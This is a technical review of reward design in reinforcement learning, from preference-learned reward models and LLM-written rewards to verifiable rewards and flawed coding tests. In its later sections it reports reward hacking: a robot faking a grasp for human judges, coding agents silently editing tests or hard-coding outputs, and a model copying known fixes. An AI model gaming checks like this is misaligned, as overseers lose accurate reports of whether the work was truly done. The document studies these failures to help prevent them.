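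In later work on the agent's limits, *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis treat the choice of the agent's reward as an optimisation problem with the designer's goals as the objective. According to *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sorg and colleagues showed that a learned reward can be worthwhile even when the designer's reward is known, notably because the agent cannot represent every policy.

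### What tuning to one learner costs

The theory justifies tuning a reward to its learner if the designer wants one good policy and judges it by a separate task metric. Once the policy works, it no longer matters whether another algorithm could have learned from the same reward.

Reusing the reward is riskier. In the example with the snack and the meal, the tuned reward fails if the agent plans three steps ahead instead of two. One step from the meal, the agent can eat it now for a reward of 1.01, or step away, come back and then eat it for 1.02. It steps away and comes back, then faces the same choice again, so it never eats the meal.

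Reward tuning can also distort research. A team might adjust a reward until its new algorithm works, then remove one component to see whether it was necessary. If performance falls, the component may be valuable, or the reward may suit the complete algorithm better. Booth and colleagues warn that such a test is inconclusive. A fairer test would use the same number of trials to tune the reward for each version, then compare both by the task metric. The problem can spread if other teams reuse the reward in a benchmark.

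Some researchers try to make learning faster while keeping the task fixed. Booth and colleagues describe a method by Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) that uses linear programming to find rewards that encode the right policy and are quick to learn from. Sowerby and colleagues called the work preliminary and had tested it mostly with one Q-learning algorithm at fixed settings. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that learning speed may depend on both the reward and the learning algorithm.

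In one of Devidze's methods, an expert watches the learner and keeps changing the reward to suit its current policy. In an earlier version, the expert designs the reward once, and any policy that is best under the new reward must also be best under the original. This preserves the original task, but the expert must already know the best policy. In a third method, the agent designs its own reward during training, without an expert. Devidze tested these methods in small environments, such as a grid of rooms and a corridor where the agent has to fetch a key.

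### How far the evidence reaches

Booth and colleagues' experiments cover one toy problem, Hungry Thirsty, chosen partly because its task metric is known. The same checks would be impossible for the many real tasks that have no agreed metric. Rewards in Hungry Thirsty also cannot depend on the agent's position, so designers have fewer ways to give helpful or misleading hints than in a typical robot task.

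The experts were 29 students, seven of them undergraduates, and one postdoctoral researcher. Passing a course that covered reinforcement learning in depth was enough to qualify. A full training run with a deep network took three to nine minutes on the researchers' computer, so an hour left little time to revise a reward function. The survey also reached people in industry, but it covered only how they had designed rewards, not how good those rewards were.

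Later studies have extended parts of this evidence without repeating the whole experiment. In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) found that an algorithm's settings and its reward often depend on each other, so a designer cannot fully optimise either without suitable values for the other. They propose optimising both together, as Booth and colleagues suggested. A designer who settles on a reward first and tunes the learning rate afterwards may therefore miss the best combination.

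The spacecraft study by Muslimani and colleagues suggests that inexperience does not explain all the mistakes. All its participants had a master's degree or doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. After each change, they could see whether the reward gave a higher return to the landing that a person preferred. But the participants who saw these returns without the alignment score ended up with rewards whose agents usually missed the pad. Because the study trained its agents with a single algorithm, it does not show whether experienced people also overfit their rewards.

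## Rewards learned from people or written by language models

Designing a reward by trial and error takes many training runs, and more than half of the experts in Booth and colleagues' experiment still submitted a reward that failed in some layouts. Researchers have therefore tried to automate parts of the design. A program can infer the reward from people's judgements or treat a written reward as evidence of what its writer meant, and a language model can write the reward code.

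### Learning a reward from comparisons

People can often recognise good behaviour that they could neither demonstrate nor describe in code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this ability to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts people's judgements and supplies the agent's reward. Three processes run at the same time:

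1. The agent acts, and a standard algorithm trains its policy on the predicted rewards.
2. The program selects pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. A person chooses the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

The Bradley-Terry formula connects rewards to answers. If R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A, the predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is

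P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

Suppose the sums are 2 for A and 1 for B. The formula then gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. If the person chooses B, training raises the predicted reward for B and lowers it for A.

The probabilities depend only on the difference between the sums, and the clips are equally long, so adding the same constant to every step's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. The answers therefore cannot determine this constant, which can decide whether an agent prefers to end an episode early, as the robot did when it left the room. Christiano and colleagues shifted the predicted rewards to an average of zero, and their agents had no early endings to exploit. They had removed early endings for a different reason, since stopping an episode when a robot falls reveals something about the task.

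The contractors spent three to five seconds on each comparison and judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the agent never learned to pass the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

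### The backflip

Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no standard reward. Training used 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares this with a reward that the researchers spent two hours writing:

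backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

The written reward also produced a backflip, but OpenAI calls that backflip "a lot less elegant". The researchers were judging their own method and had made the 900 comparisons themselves, so the result is better evidence that comparisons can be quick and convenient than that they produce better behaviour.

### Why a reward model can be easier to learn from

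A person can tell which of two failures came closer to success, whereas a success test gives both the same reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that drives at random rarely overtakes another car. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's score.

A reward model can help even when nobody adds such hints. In some experiments, a program answered the comparisons by checking which clip had the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these answers, agents on the robot tasks did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model gives positive rewards to any behaviour that usually comes before a high reward. In a corridor, for instance, it might reward the last few steps before the goal as well as reaching the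 goal.

Comparisons can therefore help make a reward both desirable and learnable, because they define the task by what people want and can supply a denser signal than a success test. However, people still have to keep judging the agent's behaviour as it changes, and somebody has to tell them what to look for.

The reward model can learn only what the judges notice. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that the robot only appeared to grasp it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. Some properties, such as motor torque, are never visible on video, so Christiano and colleagues dropped the penalty for large torques that the standard robot tasks include. A designer who cares about energy use would still have to write a torque penalty by hand.

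*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) replaces the human judge with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. The model compares a simulated robot arm's attempts in pairs or larger groups. This saves human labour, but the reward then reflects the model's judgement, including its mistakes.

People can provide demonstrations instead of comparisons, and a program can look for a reward that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many different rewards can explain the same demonstration. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The program therefore needs a further rule for choosing among the possible rewards.

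### When the agent exploits the reward model

Training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including behaviour unlike anything people have judged. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. Asking people about the agent's latest behaviour lets them correct such faults.

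Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised responses for a small model's score and tracked the gold model's score for them.

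One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the program generates n responses and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. The gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the responses have moved from the original policy's, and α and β are fitted constants. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with R = d(α − β log d).

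Random errors alone would not explain the fall. Suppose the predicted reward equals the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in predicted reward is then a gain in true reward, so further optimisation would not make the true reward worse. The small models' errors must therefore have had some other pattern, such as being larger on unusual responses.

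A common precaution is to penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they warn that the result may depend on their settings. To stop at the peak, a designer has to know when the true score starts to fall, which the reward model cannot show. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends checking the final system against human judgements not used in training.

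### How much more data helps

More comparisons make a reward model harder to exploit, but the benefit grows slowly. In a mathematical model by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, more optimisation cannot raise this limit and may make the policy worse.

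They tested the dependence on M using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold scores. For the smallest reward models they trained, a curve proportional to log M fitted about equally well.

If the gain is exactly proportional to √log M, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gain by only 40%. Doubling the gain achieved with 600 comparisons would take 600⁴, or about 130 billion, comparisons.

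The experiments used neither human judgements nor actual policy training. The theory also assumes that the researchers choose the pairs in advance, so it does not cover asking about new behaviour during training. Aouad and colleagues cite other partial remedies, such as combining several reward models or adjusting rewards pessimistically. One paper they cite found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Training a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, can also make its quality rise and then fall.

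### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design starts from a reward that a person has already written. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that an agent should treat this reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the environments the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the training environment:

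P(written reward w̃ | intended reward w) ∝ exp(β × V(w̃, w))

V(w̃, w) is the average return, under the intended reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment. The constant β represents how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this formula gives a probability for each possible intended reward.

In the main example of "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer forgets about it. Reward functions that penalise, ignore or favour lava would all have produced the same behaviour on these maps, so all three remain plausible as what the designer wants. A reward function that values grass above dirt would have produced different routes, so it is unlikely to be what the designer wants.

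On a new map with lava, the robot samples several plausible rewards and plans for the worst of them. Suppose entering a dirt cell gives a reward of −0.1. A short route crosses two dirt cells and two lava cells, while a long route crosses eight dirt cells. The robot considers three equally likely rewards for entering a lava cell.

| Route | Lava = −10 | Lava = 0 | Lava = +10 | Average | Worst case |
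|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, through lava | −20.2 | −0.2 | 19.8 | −0.2 | −20.2 |
| Long, around it | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The robot would drive through the lava if it planned by the average, but it goes around when it plans for the worst case. In small grid worlds, robots that planned for the worst case entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. Worst-case planning worked even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each cell. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

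The same caution would make the robot take the long route even if the new cells contained gold worth +10 each. Worst-case planning also depends on where the reward's zero point is set, so *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes an alternative that compares each state's reward with that of a reference state.

Inverse reward design addresses desirability in new environments but does not make a reward easier to learn from. The designer still has to write a reward that works in training and provide a set of possible rewards that includes one close to the intended reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also explicitly assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only weighted sums of features in their experiments, and their method repeatedly solves a planning problem, which is a bottleneck in larger environments.

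### Eureka: a language model writes the code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the job of writing rewards to GPT-4, a language model. Eureka works as follows:

1. The program gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the states and actions, but no existing reward.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each of which reports its terms separately.
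3. The program trains an agent on every reward that runs without errors and scores each agent on a task metric.
4. It returns the best reward to GPT-4, together with the metric and the value of every term at several points in training.
5. GPT-4 writes 16 modified versions, and the cycle repeats.

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds of up to 16 rewards, so they tried as many as 400 rewards per task, whereas Booth and colleagues' participants tried about four each.

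The statistics for each term help GPT-4 decide what to change. For instance, a term that hardly varies during training gives the agent little guidance, and GPT-4 could not tell this from the final score alone. Without these statistics, the average normalised score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

The paper prints one reward for turning an object in a robot hand. An early version rewarded a larger distance between the fingertips and the object, and a revision rewarded closeness instead. The revision also added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. If the speed ω is above 0.5, the penalty is

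0.2 × exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

This penalty is about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 but 0.001 at 1.5, so it almost disappears at the speeds it should discourage most. Eureka selects a reward by the trained agent's score, so it can keep a term that does the opposite of what its name suggests.

Eureka mainly addresses learnability. A person must still supply the task metric, the task description and a simulator, and the reward can be no more desirable than the metric used to select it. On 20 of the tasks, this metric was a plain success test, which is easy to write but often hard to learn from. Eureka thus automates trial-and-error reward design, and it has the same risk of overfitting the reward to one algorithm.

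### How strong is the claim of human-level design?

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that it outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. However, the 83% appears to count ties as wins. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other, which is 24 of 29, or 83%.

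The comparison also gave Eureka far more attempts to score well on the metric. Eureka's reward was the best of up to 400 candidates. The human reward came with the benchmark, and the experts who wrote it may not have tuned it for that metric. However, the training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards, which gave them an advantage. A fairer comparison would give people and the language model the same number of training runs.

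Eureka can also start from a reward written by a person. On several tasks, this worked better than starting from scratch or using the human reward alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

Even with a better reward, an agent can still need a good starting policy. Ma and colleagues used Eureka to train a simulated hand to spin a pen, but an agent trained from scratch could not complete a single cycle. When they instead trained it first to turn the pen to random positions, then on the spinning sequence with the same reward, the hand spun the pen for many cycles in a row.

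The task metric can also miss what people want. Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Although the new gait was slightly slower, a large majority of the 20 people who watched videos of both gaits preferred it to the one Eureka had found using the metric.

### Doing without a given metric

Later systems change what the person supplies. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) reviews several of them. Text2Reward (2024) writes reward code from a user's request and the environment's code, then revises it after human feedback. ORSO (2024) saves training time by concentrating on the most promising candidate reward functions. STRIDE (2025) applies a cycle like Eureka's to humanoid walking. *RDA* (2026) works without a task metric.

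Cardenoso and Caarls' own system, LEARN-Opt, uses a written description of the robot and the task, and needs no metric or simulator source code. A language model proposes a way to measure success and writes code that ranks the trained agents. The system builds three such evaluators and combines their votes to choose the best reward. The search otherwise resembles Eureka's.

They ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks. The following table shows how well agents performed when trained with random seeds not used in the search.

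| Task and measure | Benchmark's reward | Eureka, average | Eureka, best of ten | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Four-legged robot: speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
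| Humanoid: speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Opening a cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On average, Eureka and LEARN-Opt both did worse than the benchmark's hand-written reward on all five tasks. The best of each system's ten runs beat it on four tasks, though some of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. Eureka almost always failed to open the cabinet, which Cardenoso and Caarls attribute to a gap between the task description and the information in the source code. LEARN-Opt did not beat the hand-written reward on the humanoid task in this test, but a version with a stronger language model as evaluator later did.

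These results do not directly contradict the 2023 ones, because Cardenoso and Caarls used a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, with only eight candidates per round, and were comparing Eureka with their own system. But the results show that a single search can easily produce a reward worse than the one a person wrote.

They also weaken the claim that LEARN-Opt needs no metric. Its search ran without one, but Cardenoso and Caarls used metrics they had written to identify the best of the ten runs. A user without a metric would have to find the best run some other way, perhaps by watching the agents. When the researchers also gave LEARN-Opt their metrics during the search, its average result beat the benchmark's reward on four of the five tasks, at least with the random seed used in the search.

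Neither team tested its rewards on a physical robot. Hundreds of training runs are practical in a fast simulator, where falls do no damage. A metric such as forward speed also doesn't measure motor heat or joint wear, so someone would have to add them before a search could find a reward that protects the robot.

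## Pass-or-fail rewards in the training of language models

Language models also learn by reinforcement, and much of this training gives a reward of 1 if an automatic check accepts the model's answer and 0 if not. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. For a maths problem, the check compares the final answer with an answer key. For a programming problem, it runs the code against a set of tests. This reward is as sparse as the contact reward for the robot arm, so premise 3 suggests that a beginner would learn nothing from it.

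### Why the model gets a signal

In this setting, the state is the text so far, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response. A network that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would write a given ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. A model pretrained on ordinary text does far better, because pretraining makes it more likely to write text that resembles a typical solution.

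*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions. The starting model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code. It solved 15.6% of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, before reinforcement learning and 77.9% after 10,400 training steps. The researchers think this worked because pretraining had already enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, so reinforcement learning only had to pick out and strengthen the good ones.

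### Comparing attempts at the same question

DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of responses to each question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and the program computes an advantage for each:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / spread

Here rᵢ is the reward for response i, and the mean and spread (standard deviation) are calculated over the group's rewards. The advantage plays the same role as the return minus the average return in the simple policy gradient update. PPO usually trains a second network, about as large as the language model, to estimate the value of a partly written response. GRPO doesn't need this network because it compares each reward with the group's mean instead.

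| Correct responses out of 16 | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | 0 | 0 |

A rare success therefore counts almost four times as much as a success in an evenly split group. If all the responses get the same reward, the question teaches the model nothing. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G responses contains both successes and failures, when each succeeds with probability p:

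1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate | Mixed groups with 16 attempts | Mixed groups with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 30% | 99.7% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 15% | 47% |

At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success and are wasted, while at 30% almost every group is useful.

An average over many problems can hide this. About 93% of the starting model's groups would have been mixed if it had solved each problem in 15.6% of attempts, but none would have been if it had always solved 15.6% of the problems and never solved the rest.

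### Choosing problems of suitable difficulty

The simplest remedy is to train on problems that the model sometimes solves. In a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and at companies that build training tasks. Several wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, about 73% of groups of 64 attempts contain both successes and failures, compared with about 28% of groups of 16.

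One person suggested mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the model may be able to solve the hardest ones later in training. Trainers might then drop a task when its success rate reaches about 70%. By the formula, such a task still gives a signal in almost every group, so they would probably drop it because the model has less left to learn from it.

A success rate of 0% may mean that a task is either very hard or impossible. To tell the difference, one founder wanted a second person to solve the task without seeing the solution.

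Trainers can also make a hard problem temporarily easier by adding a hint, as *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* proposes. If a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 30%, the share of groups of 16 attempts that contain both passes and failures rises from 15% to 99.7%. However, the model must eventually solve the problem without the hint.

*VH-GPO* (2026) uses a second model as a teacher only when every attempt in a group fails. The teacher starts from a state that the student reached and completes the task. The program then restores states along the teacher's path and looks for the earliest one from which the student can finish by itself. The training example combines the student's beginning, a short stretch by the teacher and the student's ending. As with the robot arm that started with the box in its grip, this method requires an environment that the program can reset to a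 chosen state.

### Credit for partial success

Another remedy is to reward some failed attempts more than others. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes several ways to do this for programming. CodeRL penalizes some kinds of failure more than others, and PPO-Coder adds credit for code whose structure resembles a reference solution. Masud and colleagues recommend using these signals only as hints and keeping the final tests as the main reward.

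*RLVP* (2026) rewards and penalizes intermediate steps. A software agent trying to fix a bug receives a bonus for running the tests or making measurable progress, and a penalty for destructive commands or for editing the test files. Four failed attempts can have four different rewards, so the model can learn even at a success rate of zero. *RLVP* argues that penalties can be used more widely than bonuses, because a program can always detect a forbidden action but cannot always measure progress. This assumes that the designer thought to forbid the action.

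Dividing by the spread can make these hints count as much as passing. Suppose four attempts fail and one of them earns a bonus of 0.1 for running the tests. Its advantage is 1.73, the same as if that attempt had passed and earned 1. The bonus has a small effect only in groups where another attempt passes. A designer therefore can't make a hint harmless by giving it a small weight, at least while the model is failing.

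*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) still defines success by the tests, but can assign different rewards to attempts with the same test result. This also gives a signal when every attempt passes, because some successful attempts involve better debugging than others.

### Why DeepSeek used rules

DeepSeek's researchers decided against using reward models for mathematics, coding and logic, whether to judge whole answers or single steps. They had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training, and retraining the models would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the system.

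They did use reward models to make the later R1 model helpful and safe, since no rule can check whether an essay is helpful. They trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. They found that when they used these rewards for more steps, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on competitive programming problems fell. This is the same overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, but in a large production model.

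Later work has brought back rewards for individual steps, but often uses rules instead of learned judges to assign them, as in *RLVP*. Masud and colleagues describe a similar system in which a compiler checks intermediate steps. These designs avoid DeepSeek's objection to learned judges, but they can still reward a step that does not lead to a solution.

A rising score also doesn't prove that the reward is a good one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2025 in which language models improved substantially even with spurious rewards. An experimenter who wants to credit the answer key for an improvement should therefore compare the results with those from a reward that carries no information about correctness.

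### Format, language and length

R1-Zero's reward had a second term, weighted equally with correctness, for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The markers let a checking program find the answer, but *Structure Over Scale* (2026) notes that a model without preparatory training has to learn this layout and the reasoning at the same time.

Suppose a model gets 20% of answers right and, independently, uses the right layout 10% of the time. If the check accepts only correct answers in the right layout, 2% of answers pass, and 28% of groups of 16 answers contain both passes and failures. If the model always used the right layout, 97% of groups would contain both. A separate reward term for layout helps the model learn it sooner. Until the model has learned it, a wrong answer in the right layout can get a high advantage in a group where every answer is wrong.

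The two terms did not measure readability. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, with about the same results in mathematics and slightly worse results in coding. The researchers accepted the lower coding results because people prefer readable output.

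R1-Zero had no reward for length, but its responses grew longer throughout training, and DeepSeek reports that R1 still overthinks simple questions. A designer could penalize length. If a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, using 2,000 more tokens for checking raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. On an easy question that the model always answers correctly, rewards within the group would differ only because of length, so the update would push towards short answers at full strength.

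Response length can also affect training when the reward has no term for it. If the training program averages each update over the tokens of a response, a token in a correct solution of 10,000 tokens is reinforced a tenth as strongly as one in a correct solution of 1,000 tokens. *Structure Over Scale* uses a different averaging method so that training does not penalise long reasoning.

### Rubrics for answers without a key

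A medical question may have no single correct answer for a program to look up. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is an early paper on extending reinforcement learning to such questions by giving each one a rubric, or list of weighted criteria. A language model judges whether the response meets each criterion. If all the criteria describe desired properties, the reward is the weight of those the response meets divided by the total weight. A response that meets criteria with weights 5 and 2 but misses one with weight 3 earns 0.7.

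Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 steps, they asked three leading models to check the criteria that the judge had newly credited. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the three models before training: medicine | 83% | 92% |
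| Agreement before training: science | 76% | 92% |
| Wrong new credits: medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong new credits: science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | Peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain | Rose until the end |

Many of the errors came from criteria with several parts. For instance, a judge might accept a response that names only a drug when the criterion requires both the drug and its main risk. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

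The reward was undesirable even with the strong judge. When the three models compared medical answers, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions if they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% if they did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

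A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the response for including something, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding faults. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading. The driving rewards had the same problem of missing terms. The evidence for this cause is only correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each configuration once, and their reference judges were also language models, which may overlook the same faults as the training judges.

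They also propose a way to decide when to stop training. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program measures how much less probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the three models' scores. A designer could therefore use the gap to choose a stopping point without outside judges, although the method needs testing on other models and tasks.

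### Software tasks that a test cannot judge

Even in programming, a test is not always available. Masud and colleagues sort rewards by what they measure, how often the model receives them and how they are combined. The kind of task largely determines what the reward measures.

| Task | Usual main reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program from a description | Compiling and passing tests | Running it is cheap |
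| Complete a fragment of code | Similarity to the real continuation, or the usefulness of retrieved code | Fragments often cannot run |
| Describe code in words | Overlap with a reference description | There is no behaviour to test |
| Fix an issue in a large project | Tests, sometimes with cheaper signals | Running all the tests is expensive |
| Find or repair a security flaw | Agreement with labelled examples, sometimes with a separate check | Reliable tests are often missing |
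| Find inputs that crash a program | How much of the code the inputs reach | The task requires exploration |

The substitutes have drawbacks. A reward for overlapping words, for example, measures wording better than meaning, so a correct description in different words can score badly.

In their survey, Masud and colleagues often recommend that designers who combine several reward signals make the other rewards conditional on correctness. Posterior-GRPO, for example, rewards good reasoning only if the code passes its tests, so good reasoning cannot make up for a program that fails. The survey cannot show how common such designs are, because it excluded papers that used a plain success signal without analysing the reward.

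### Tests that reject correct work

A verifiable reward is only as desirable as the check that determines it. The best evidence on the quality of coding tests comes from benchmarks, which use the same kind of task that much of the training uses. SWE-bench gives a model a bug report from a real software project and runs hidden tests on its fix. OpenAI built a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified, by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 of them.

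In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reports an audit of 138 of these problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description did not require. One set of tests used a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so correct fixes without a function of that name failed.
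- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. One description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The audit covered only hard problems, where flaws are probably more common. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that as well and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human judgement found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, and others were too loose and accepted incomplete fixes. The engineers considered loose tests the most common flaw in 9.4% of the tasks, while the automated review did so in 4.1%.

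The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, but by these counts only 66% to 73% of its tasks were sound. They must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Models passed some of these because the tests were loose, and may have passed others from memory. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

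An overly strict test can waste a training task or, worse, reward cheating. Suppose 15 attempts fix a bug correctly but fail because they lack the required function name, and a sixteenth passes by changing the test file. The sixteenth attempt gets an advantage of 3.87, the highest possible in a group of 16, and the update discourages all 15 correct solutions.

### Passing without solving the task

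ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al., 2025) corrupts tests so that they contradict the task description. According to *SpecGuard* (2026), coding agents commonly changed the tests or wrote the expected outputs directly into their programs, without reporting the contradiction.

A model can also pass by copying a known solution. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, studied this on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor that summarises the study, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found the existing fix in the project's history or on the web in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

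If the two runs are otherwise comparable, the model had copied fixes for about 55% of all tasks, yet its score fell by only 14 percentage points, so it could solve most of those tasks without copying. A high rate of copying therefore does not prove that the model lacks the skill. But a training reward that scores copying and solving equally gives the model no reason to practise solving. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions.

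*SpecBench* (2026) measures a less obvious failure by giving agents a description and visible tests that check each feature separately, then running hidden tests that combine the features as a real user would. All the leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the code and was larger for smaller models.

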